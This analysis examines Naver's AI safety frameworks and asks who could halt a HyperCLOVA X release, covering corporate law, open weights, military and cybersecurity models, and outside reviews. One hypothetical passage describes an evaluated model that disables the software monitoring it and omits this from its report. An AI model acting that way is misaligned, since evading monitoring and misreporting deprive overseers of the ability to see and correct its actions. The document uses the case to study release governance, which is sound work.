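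Naver has an internal audit office that supports the Audit Committee, whose members are all outside directors. Staff also monitor internal systems for unusual transactions. Employees receive a request through the system to explain any irregularity, and auditors step in if the explanation is inadequate. Every year Naver audits compliance with its ethical standards and reports the results to the Audit Committee. In 2023, it took 11 disciplinary measures for breaches of its ethics rules, including one dismissal.

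None of this work is about AI safety, and neither framework mentions the audit office. The Audit Committee could still consider AI safety. Samil PwC's *AI 시대 감사위원회의 역할변화와 대응전략*, a guide for audit committees, recommends that they oversee risk management and compliance in a company's use of AI, even when the full board is mainly responsible for AI.

An experienced auditor could do most of this kind of audit from documents and interviews, and none of it would require testing models. The auditor could pick ten AI services that Naver launched in the past year and look for the impact grade, evaluation results and safety consultation date for each. The auditor could also check whether teams had fixed the faults before launch, and whether the AI Safety Center had raised objections that the board never heard about.

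Naver already has a similar process for bribery risks. Managers assess them, an internal review and an outside certifier check the controls, and the Risk Management Committee receives the results. The company could apply much the same procedure to AI without creating a new body, although the auditors would need access to the working group's records, including the findings it decided not to pass on.

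## Whether anyone can stop a HyperCLOVA X release

Someone who claims that Naver "can block" a HyperCLOVA X release could mean any of four things:

- A written rule forbids the release of such a system.
- Naver has named a body that makes the final decision.
- That body has the legal power to make the developers obey.
- That body has stopped a release before.

If no one enforces a rule, compliance depends on the developers' goodwill. A board may have the final say on every issue it receives but receive very few. Staff can't be sure that anyone will use a legal power against a profitable launch until someone has done so.

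### Who has each kind of power

| Who | Written rule telling them to stop a release | Named final decision-maker | Legal power to enforce | Known case of stopping one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud's developers | For misuse in ASF 2024; unclear in ASF 2.0 | No | Only over their own work | None |
| AI Safety Center | Unclear in ASF 2.0 | No | None stated | None |
| Working group and CRO | No | No | Whatever the chief executive or board delegates | None |
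| Naver's chief executive | No | No | Direct over Naver's services, indirect over Naver Cloud | None |
| Naver's board or its committee | No | Yes | Direct over Naver, indirect over Naver Cloud | None |
| Naver Cloud's chief executive and board | No | No | Direct | None |

ASF 2024 does not specify who applies its rules on withholding systems, but the developers would probably face them first. The entries for ASF 2.0 are unclear because Naver does not define its "safety standards".

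The last row is the most surprising because neither framework gives a role to Naver Cloud's directors or its chief executive, Kim Yu-won, who could probably stop an upload with one phone call. Naver names its own board instead, which is further from the developers and has to act through another company.

Developers also have a practical veto, because someone has to finish the model and upload it. But neither framework protects an employee who refuses.

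### A worrying result in a new model

Suppose Naver Cloud has finished a large new HyperCLOVA X model and plans to publish its weights in two weeks. An evaluator asks it 200 times to repair a faulty server on an isolated network. In six runs, the model switches off the software that monitors it and leaves this out of its report. The evaluator finds this alarming, while the developers think it is a clumsy repair. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 6%, so both sides would benefit from more testing.

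Under ASF 2024, Naver might release a HyperCLOVA X model before the next quarterly review is due. In January 2026 Naver built a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia B200 processors. ZDNet Korea reported that Naver expected the cluster to cut a large training job from about 18 months to six weeks. At that speed, Naver could train a whole large model between two reviews.

The evaluator could still raise the result with the Future AI Center. The rules on withholding a system cover only misuse, so the evaluator would have to argue that the model has a high need for guardrails. If the others rejected this argument and the working group did not take the matter to the board, Naver Cloud could publish the model on schedule.

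ASF 2.0 has no loss-of-control review, but the evaluator can turn to the AI Safety Center, whose guidance the developers should follow. A model that disables its own monitoring would arguably also fail the safety evaluation.

Publishing a model's weights may not count as launching a service, so the developers could say that the evaluation belongs later, when a team builds a product on the model. If they did use the impact assessment matrix, a general-purpose model would need suitable safety measures before release. They might publish the model with an instruction never to touch monitoring software, but anyone who downloaded the model could delete that instruction. The AI Safety Center could object and the CRO could take the objection to the board, but ASF 2.0 doesn't require either step.

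The evaluator would have a better rule to cite in 2024 and better allies in 2026.

### What the frameworks leave open

| Question | ASF 2024 | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report a worrying result? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does the release wait for a decision? | Yes for misuse, if the need for guardrails is high; not stated for loss of control | Some steps must come before launch, but there is no rule to wait for managers or the board |
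| What happens if nobody decides? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who may appeal? | Not stated | Not stated |

The most important of these questions is whether the release must wait for the board's decision, because that determines who benefits from a slow process. If the staff discussion takes five days, the working group another five and the board seven, the decision arrives after 17 days. If a release planned for day 14 has to wait, Naver Cloud publishes the weights three days late at worst; otherwise, it publishes them three days before the board decides.

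A rule to wait also keeps a release on hold when nobody has decided, which gives the product team a strong reason to press the board for an answer. Without the rule, the release goes ahead on its launch date by default, so a manager who wants the launch has no reason to hurry the board.

The drawback is that evaluators would sometimes hold up harmless models, perhaps because of a badly designed test. Naver could limit this by letting any hold expire after, say, ten working days unless the CRO or the board extended it. Both the evaluator and the product team should be able to appeal, since either could be wrong. Naver may already have internal procedures like these, but it has not put them in either framework.

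### How Naver's board could bind Naver Cloud

Naver Cloud is a separate company with its own directors, so a vote by Naver's board does not automatically bind it. Under South Korea's Commercial Act, a company's own board decides how to run its business, even if another company owns it.

A parent company controls a subsidiary mainly through its votes as a shareholder. It can elect the subsidiary's directors by a simple majority. To remove a director before their term ends, it needs two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, and those votes must represent at least a third of all shares. The same majority can change the subsidiary's articles of incorporation. Naver could probably change Naver Cloud's articles to require shareholder approval before Naver Cloud publishes the weights of a large model.

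If Naver Cloud's directors defied Naver over the model in the example, Naver could demand a shareholders' meeting and replace them. Such a meeting normally needs two weeks' notice, which is all the time the evaluator had, but a parent that owns every share can skip most of the formalities. Naver would hardly ever need to do this, because the directors know it can replace them, and a call from its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, would almost certainly be enough.

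Naver's management already seems to influence how Naver Cloud uses its computers. *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"* (장, 2026), an interview about a government cybersecurity project, attributes the decision to commit 4,000 processors, worth about 200 billion won, to "Naver's management". The phrase may loosely include Naver Cloud's own managers. But if the parent company can direct spending on that scale, it can surely delay a model upload.

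Giving such orders carries some legal risk, because a parent that uses its influence to instruct a subsidiary's directors can be liable as if it were a director itself. The risk seems small for a delay on safety grounds. Naver Cloud's directors also have their own reason to cooperate, since the general duty to supervise risk and internal controls, which Park and colleagues describe, should apply to them as much as to Naver's directors.

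Naver has the most direct control over services it runs itself. For example, it can keep a model out of AI Tab without asking Naver Cloud. It has less direct control over what Naver Cloud sells to businesses or publishes for download, although mistakes there are harder to undo.

Neither framework clearly covers Naver Cloud, the company's main model developer. ASF 2024 addresses "everyone at NAVER working in the field" and cites safety updates to HyperCLOVA X as an example of a technical safeguard. ASF 2.0 refers to "Team NAVER" and to model development. Both passages would be odd if the frameworks excluded Naver Cloud. Naver Cloud also follows at least one group policy, since its model reports refer to Naver's AI ethics guidelines, but those reports don't mention the AI Safety Framework.

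Naver seems to intend the framework to cover Naver Cloud. Naver Cloud's board could make this binding with a short resolution that adopts ASF 2.0 and forbids staff to publish weights without a named person's approval. Neither framework mentions such a resolution, though one may exist.

### HyperCLOVA X releases since June 2024

| Release | How Naver released it | Safety information | Sign-off described |
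|---|---|---|---|
| SEED 0.5B, 2025 | Open weights | The THINK report gives its cost and benchmark results, but no safety results | None in that report |
| THINK, June 2025 | Open version planned for later | Filtered data, red-teaming and refusal training, but no safety scores | None |
| 32B Think, December 2025 | Open weights | Ethics guidelines and training on human preferences, but no safety results | None |
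| 8B Omni, December 2025 | Open weights | The introduction lists tests of performance and speech quality | None in the introduction |
| AI Tab search model, June 2026 | Inside Naver's service | Naver reported a CHEC 2.0 check of the service, without results | None |
| SEED 4B, June 2026 | Unveiled for military use | ZDNet Korea's October summary covers its uses, not its safety tests | None in that summary |

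*HyperCLOVA X THINK* gives the most detailed account of safety work. When the team prepared examples for the model to imitate, it used an AI judge to score ordinary answers for helpfulness and safety, and removed those with low scores. For the examples with written-out reasoning, the paper describes checking the format, the language and whether a computer could verify the final answer, but not scoring them for safety. Reasoning was the model's main new ability, so those examples deserved at least as much scrutiny. Later stages, such as red-teaming, may have caught some of the problems.

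*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* lists its many contributors by role, including data, evaluation, model planning, and business and brand strategy (five people). None of the roles is safety or release approval. This is weak evidence, because a lawyer or a member of the CRO's staff could approve a model without appearing in a research paper. But a reader can't tell from the paper who approved the release, or whether anyone outside the development team had to.

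The third report, *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, 2026), describes a model that takes in and produces text, images and sound. Its speech system captures the characteristics of a person's voice from a recording and uses them to generate new speech. This can help an assistant sound natural, but it could also help a fraudster imitate someone's relative on the phone. A safety review should have covered whether to publish the speech system and whether to limit it to a few approved voices.

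Naver's developers published more safety results before the framework than in the later reports on THINK and 32B Think. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* of April 2024 included human safety ratings and the success rates of red-team attacks. The comparison is slightly unfair, because that report introduced a family of models, while the later ones concentrate on reasoning and images. Still, one would expect a new safety framework to lead to more published results.

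None of these reports mentions a delay or a refusal on safety grounds. The 500-billion-parameter model is the only obvious candidate for such a delay, but large models run late for many reasons, and nothing suggests that safety was one of them in this case. According to 현, Naver Cloud wanted the model to compete in the second half of 2026, and ZDNet Korea reported at the end of October that work on a larger model was still under way.

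There is no confirmed case of anyone at Naver stopping a HyperCLOVA X release over safety. Naver may have delayed a model quietly, since companies rarely announce that they have missed a launch date. A good safety process might also fix most problems before anyone sets a launch date.

### After the weights are public

If a model runs only on Naver's servers, the company can act on a problem it finds after launch by filtering answers, blocking an abusive customer or switching the model off. The board could decide late and still prevent most of the harm.

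Publishing the weights removes these options. If Naver later publishes a safer version, people with bad intentions can keep using the old one. They can also retrain the model on a fairly small set of examples to make it answer requests it used to refuse. Naver Cloud released 32B Think and 8B Omni under a custom licence that allows commercial use with conditions. A licence gives Naver grounds to sue a company that breaks the terms, but it won't stop an anonymous criminal.

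The copies also spread quickly. The SEED models were downloaded 500,000 times in their first month. At a steady rate, about 117,000 of those downloads would have come in the first week, so a board decision one week after release would have been far too late. Some were probably repeat downloads by the same people or by automated systems, but anyone with one copy can share it.

Open weights let small companies use a good Korean model cheaply, hospitals and factories keep their data on their own machines, and outside researchers look for faults that Naver missed. For most small models, these benefits probably outweigh the risks. But Naver has to weigh the two before the upload, so whoever approves the upload in effect makes the final decision, regardless of the board's title.

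### Naver Cloud's military work

SEED 4B, Naver Cloud's small model for drones and military vehicles, can analyse video, speech and documents in real time on limited hardware, 한 reported. In March 2026 the company began working with Konan Technology on language models for defence and manufacturing. It also has an agreement with a research centre at Korea University covering AI for military command, control and battlefield awareness. The OECD's *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the Korea University agreement as a "hazard", meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so.

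Whether ASF 2.0 covers this work depends partly on what Naver means by applying the framework to the AI services that it "develops and uses". A system that Naver Cloud builds for an army to operate is covered if the phrase means services that Naver either develops or uses, but not if it means services that Naver both develops and uses. The reference to developing models supports the broader reading, but almost everything else in the framework is about consumer services.

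Even on the broader reading, the matrix handles military systems badly. Defence is not on the AI Basic Act's list of high-impact areas, and the Act exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or security if a presidential decree specifies it. A model that helps soldiers identify targets would therefore probably fall in the general domain. Because its impact is high, the matrix would grade it a "notable" risk, as it would a hospital appointment reminder.

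The framework's values don't fit battlefield systems well either. Naver writes that it designs services to prevent AI from "threatening anyone's life or physical safety". A battlefield system may help soldiers threaten an enemy's life, even if it only summarises reports or points out vehicles. There are good arguments for a democratic country to have such systems, but Naver would need different questions to review them. For example, it could ask how often a model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, and whether an operator has time to check.

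The armed forces presumably run their own tests, and officers know more about combat than Naver's safety staff, which is a reasonable argument for letting the military decide how to use a system. Naver Cloud still has to decide whether to build or supply it. Naver also promises to keep evaluating services after launch, but on a closed military network it would depend on the customer to report problems.

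### The cybersecurity model

Naver Cloud's consortium beat one led by SK Telecom to win the government's cybersecurity project (The Korea Herald, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026). The consortium's 33 members will build two models. HyperCLOVA X is to specialise in defence and LG's EXAONE in attack.

That division makes Naver's own model sound safer than it may be, because a model that can find weaknesses in order to fix them can often help an attacker exploit them. 박 (2026) reported in the Electronic Times article *네이버-LG, 18일 보안 특화 AI 개발 착수…“세계 1위 도전”* that both models will learn from the same security data in different ways. The consortium will then test them against each other to improve both. Its 830 terabytes of data include records of real attacks, and it will use the data for work such as analysing weaknesses and reproducing attacks.

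The consortium has an evaluation and verification team, which could also test for misuse. But testing the models against each other measures how capable they are, so a better score for the attack model is both a success for the project and a reason for more caution about releasing it.

ASF 2.0 covers at least part of this project more clearly than it covers the military work. The consortium will try the models in seven fields, including electricity, finance and telecommunications. Energy supply and nuclear facilities are on the AI Basic Act's list, so a security agent at a power company could belong to the special domain and need an impact assessment before launch. The assessment would be useful because such agents may connect to firewalls and monitoring systems. *네이버, '보안 AI' 품었다…GPU·데이터·실증 역량 앞세워* (장, 2026) noted that limiting the agents' permissions and controlling their actions would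 be important in practice.

But the consortium also plans to release what it builds as open source for commercial use. A public download has no particular field of use, so it would probably count as general-domain and broad-scope, and Naver would only have to establish suitable safety measures in advance. Naver could therefore review the same model less strictly for public download than for supervised use by a power company, where its strictest review would apply.

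The 2024 matrix would have been harder to satisfy. It ruled out deploying special-purpose models with a high need for guardrails, and a cyberattack model would probably have been one. Society worries about cyberattacks, and Naver included them among the harms in its 2024 red-teaming challenge. If the developers could lower the need for guardrails, Naver could have opened the model to authorised users, but not to the public.

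The consortium has serious reasons to release its models openly. Korean security companies could build products on them without depending on foreign suppliers, and defenders need to know what attackers can do. Attackers can also use other open models. As a compromise, the consortium could publish the defence model after careful testing and give the attack model only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.1. ZDNet Korea's account of the release plan does not distinguish between the two models.

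The government has one scheduled chance to intervene. It is lending the consortium 256 B200 processors for five months, after which a review will decide whether to extend the loan for another five. Work was due to start on 18 September 2026, so the review should come around February 2027. The threat of losing the processors is weak, because Naver Cloud has committed 4,000 of its own, about 94% of the B200s in the project. The review may also not be about safety, since 장 lists the ministry's main criteria for choosing the consortium as technology, experience, feasibility, market potential and wider impact, and safety is not among them.

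Naver's board could tell Naver Cloud not to publish the HyperCLOVA X model, although by then Naver Cloud may have promised the government it would. The attack model is based on EXAONE, which belongs to LG's AI research institute. Naver's directors have no votes there, so to stop that model's release they would have to persuade LG or rely on whatever the consortium's contract allows.

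## Outside checks and comparison with other developers

Outsiders advise Naver, test Korean AI systems and certify one of Naver's services. None of them can stop a HyperCLOVA X release, except perhaps the government if Naver breaks the law.

### Advisers

In ASF 2.0, Naver promises to seek advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions. It does not name the experts or say how it chooses them, whether they see test results before a launch, or whether anyone else can read their advice. The promise appears in the chapter on sharing experience, not the one on governance, and the three-layer table does not include the experts, so Naver can ignore their advice.

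Naver's User Protection and Self-Regulation Committee has a longer public record. It started work in September 2023 and reviews how the company treats users and merchants. One of its four subcommittees covers data and AI. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Self-Regulation Committee Releases 1st Activity Report... Rated "Very Excellent"* (2024) reported that the committee met eight times before its first report, which rated Naver's work "very excellent". AI safety was not among the seven topics that report concentrated on, which included seller management and malicious reviews.

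The second annual report, which seems to date from July 2025, did cover AI. According to AI Matters' *Naver Releases Annual Report on AI Safety and Commerce Improvements*, the committee had worked on an AI safety framework. The committee also recommended training and clearer accountability and governance principles for AI safety. Naver later created the AI Safety Center, whose duties include training, and published the three-layer table. If the committee's advice led to either, that would be the clearest case of outsiders changing Naver's arrangements. But the committee can only recommend, and it was partly reviewing its own work.

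### The AI Safety Institute and the TTA

South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, tests AI systems. In an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, its director, Kim Myung-joo, said that the institute provides evidence but does not authorise or halt releases. Companies and the government then decide whether to launch a system or restrict its dangerous features.

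The institute also has no guaranteed access to models before launch. Kim said companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, and called for diplomacy and new rules to secure access. Naver could presumably refuse a test. ASF 2.0 lists the institute as a collaborator but does not commit Naver to giving it access to unreleased models.

Kim's examples of the institute's work included a safety evaluation for the national foundation model project, assessments at Kakao and the National Assembly before they used AI, and joint research with Singapore on agents. Kim did not mention testing a Naver system, though the institute may have done so.

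A test by the institute could fill some gaps in Naver's published work. Kim wants evaluators to watch agents use tools to complete whole tasks in a virtual environment. In a cyberattack test, for example, the agent would have to find a weakness, get into a system and reach a target, rather than just solve separate security puzzles. Such a test would suit the models that Naver Cloud's cybersecurity consortium is building. The institute has also asked the government for an isolated test facility that Korean companies could share.

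Naver also lists the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which develops technical standards and certifies products, as a collaborator. ASF 2.0 doesn't mention a TTA test or certificate for any Naver system, and it doesn't give the TTA a say over launches.

### AI Tab's certificate

In November 2026 Naver announced that AI Tab had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The standard covers security, ethics, risk management and governance, from development to operation. *네이버 'AI탭', 경영시스템 국제표준 ISO·IEC 42001 획득* (박, 2026) reported that the audit covered Naver as both the producer of the AI model and the provider of the service. The audit rated CHEC 2.0 as good practice. An executive from LRQA, a certification company, attended the award ceremony with Naver's CRO, Yoo Bong-seok.

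The certificate is the best outside evidence that Naver's process exists in practice, because auditors normally ask for records as well as policies. 박 also said that Naver uses two internal tools across the company, N-ARTI to identify and classify risks and N-ASET to evaluate safety.

However, this kind of audit assesses how a company manages AI, not whether a particular product is safe enough. Suppose Naver's standard allowed one wrong booking in a hundred. An auditor could confirm that staff had measured the error rate and followed the procedure, without deciding whether one in a hundred was acceptable.

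The certificate also came four months after AI Tab's full launch, so it was not a condition of that launch. Losing it would embarrass Naver, but AI Tab could keep running. The certificate covers AI Tab, not every use of HyperCLOVA X. Naver Cloud trained the model behind AI Tab, and it is unclear how much of its work the auditors examined.

### Whether a regulator could halt a release

Under the AI Basic Act, the science ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. It could probably use this power against a hospital service that launched without the required risk management plan. But the power depends on a breach of the Act, so it does not appear to let the ministry hold back a model simply because a test suggests it is dangerous.

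### METR's comparison

Two independent reviews have examined Naver's framework. Both quote the English text of ASF 2024 and came out before July 2026, so neither covers ASF 2.0.

In December 2025 METR compared the safety policies of 12 companies, checking each for nine common elements. It recorded whether an element was present, not how good it was. ASF 2024 had five of them:

- safeguards for deployed models
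- conditions for halting deployment
- a schedule for evaluations
- accountability arrangements
- a commitment to update the policy

Naver's framework lacked thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting development, methods for bringing out a model's full abilities during tests, and security for model weights. Six companies' frameworks had all nine elements, and only Cohere's had fewer than Naver's.

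Naver was the only one of the 12 developers without a commitment to secure its model weights. This matters mainly for models Naver does not release, such as the one inside AI Tab, since anyone can already download the weights of its open models. The lack of conditions for halting development is more serious because Naver had promised in Seoul to stop developing any model whose risks it could not contain.

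METR was fairly generous about halting deployment, because a yes-or-no comparison cannot show how tentative Naver's rule on refusing to deploy was.

### Scores from SaferAI

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 companies for SaferAI, a research organisation. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The scores are based only on the published frameworks, not on what the companies did in practice.

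| Area | Naver | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 10% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 7% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 18% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Decision-making, within governance | 13% | 29% | 54% (G42) |
| Board committee overseeing risk, within governance | 90% | 0% | 90% (Naver and OpenAI) |

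Naver ranked eleventh overall but seventh for governance, ahead of xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. It owes much of its governance rank to one line in ASF 2024, which names the board or its Risk Management Committee as the final decision-maker. Naver scored 90% on the criterion this line addresses. That criterion makes up a tenth of the governance score, so it contributed 9 of Naver's 18 points.

The decision-making score is an average of four criteria. Naver got 50% for its rules on when to deploy a system and 0% for naming the people responsible for each risk, having a risk committee of managers, and planning how to escalate incidents.

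Two of these judgements are debatable. The board criterion is oversight of "all decisions involving risk", but Naver's working group chooses which issues the board hears about. If the board score were 50%, Naver's governance score would fall to about 14%. The working group also closely resembles a risk committee of managers, but Stelling and colleagues gave it no credit as one, though they gave it 25% as a possible central risk function. If it had earned 50% as a committee, the governance score would rise to about 21%, just above the median. Naver's governance text is therefore roughly average for this group, or a little worse.

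The study also gave Naver 90% for how often it evaluates models, because of the three-month and sixfold rules. OpenAI scored zero on this criterion. But Naver scored zero for explaining how its testers would bring out a model's dangerous abilities. A developer can score well for its schedule without having decided what to test, and the researchers acknowledge that they measured whether commitments exist, not how good they are.

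The best framework scored only 34%, so a low score does not show that Naver is unusually reckless. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's high governance scores but has no obvious effect on Naver's.

ASF 2.0 would probably get a similar total. Without the three-month rule, Naver would lose about 4.5 points in risk treatment, or 1.1 overall, but it might gain credit for the CRO and the AI Safety Center. If the score for an executive risk officer rose from 0% to 50%, and the score for a central risk function rose from 25% to 75%, governance would gain about 3.3 points, or 0.8 overall. The 50% and 75% scores are guesses, but they illustrate how Naver defined its safety staff better in 2026 while weakening its rules for testing models.

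### Who decides at other developers

The table below compares Naver's two frameworks with the American policies that METR reviewed in December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as the latest.

| Framework | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can overrule | Does a stated result require a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver, ASF 2024 | Departments, brought together by the Future AI Center | Board or Risk Management Committee | Nobody named | For misuse, yes; for loss of control, no |
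| Naver, ASF 2.0 | Service teams, guided by the AI Safety Center | Board or Risk Management Committee | Nobody named | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Staff, who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named, though the board receives the reports | Yes, if Anthropic cannot provide the required safeguards |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Staff and a Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person they choose | A safety committee of the board | Yes, at set capability levels, until safeguards are ready |
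| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Staff | An "appropriate governance function" | Nobody named | No firm rule |

Anthropic's last entry is probably out of date. In a later revision of their paper, Stelling and colleagues noted that version 3 of Anthropic's framework, released in February 2026, removed the company's commitments to pause on its own. Anthropic explained the change publicly at length, whereas Naver dropped its loss-of-control reviews without mentioning them in ASF 2.0.

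Naver is clearer than Google DeepMind about who decides. The previous version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils, but version 3.0 replaced them with the vague phrase in the table. Naver also has an advantage on paper over Anthropic and OpenAI because its directors make the final decision. Anthropic and OpenAI leave that decision to executives, who are under more direct pressure to launch products.

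OpenAI's board committee can demand reports and information from management, a power that Naver's framework does not mention. The committee can also reverse a decision after the chief executive has made it.

The American policies also describe more of what happens before a decision. At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation, although OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. Naver does not describe any document that the board should receive.

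OpenAI's policy also specifies some of the results that matter. For instance, if a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. People could still disagree about whether a model had reached that level, but the policy states the danger they would be assessing. ASF 2024 refers only to a "high" need for guardrails, without defining what counts as high.

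All three American policies in the table leave room to accept more risk if competitors are already creating similar risks. Naver's text is stricter on this point because it has no such clause. However, its 2024 review schedule covers only frontier AI, so the reviews could lapse if Naver's models fall behind.

### Allowing for weaker models

HyperCLOVA X is well behind the best American models, so it would be unreasonable to expect Naver to write rules as detailed as those models' developers have about, say, AI systems that automate AI research. METR has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI that Naver could adapt.

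A company does not need a leading model to have good reporting rules. Magic, a developer of coding models, requires its engineers to tell its leaders and board immediately if a model passes the company's performance thresholds. A staff member must also report to the board every quarter. Naver could easily adopt both rules, however capable HyperCLOVA X is.

Strong rules at smaller companies may be less impressive than they seem. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies behind the frontier may face less pressure to carry out their commitments, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish. No known case has tested Naver's promise that the board will decide.

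### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's commitments faced such a test in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was expected in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

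OpenAI's written policy may not have required this decision. The strict thresholds in version 2 cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the researchers' concerns may have been about something else. OpenAI may have changed the policy since, or its leaders may have decided that the results were bad enough. A company can stop a release without a precise rule, and Naver could too. But the results of OpenAI's internal safety tests changed its plans, and there is no known example of this for HyperCLOVA X.

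The public learned about the decision because a newspaper reported it and OpenAI confirmed it. Naver's unreleased models get much less press attention, so a similar decision there could easily go unnoticed.
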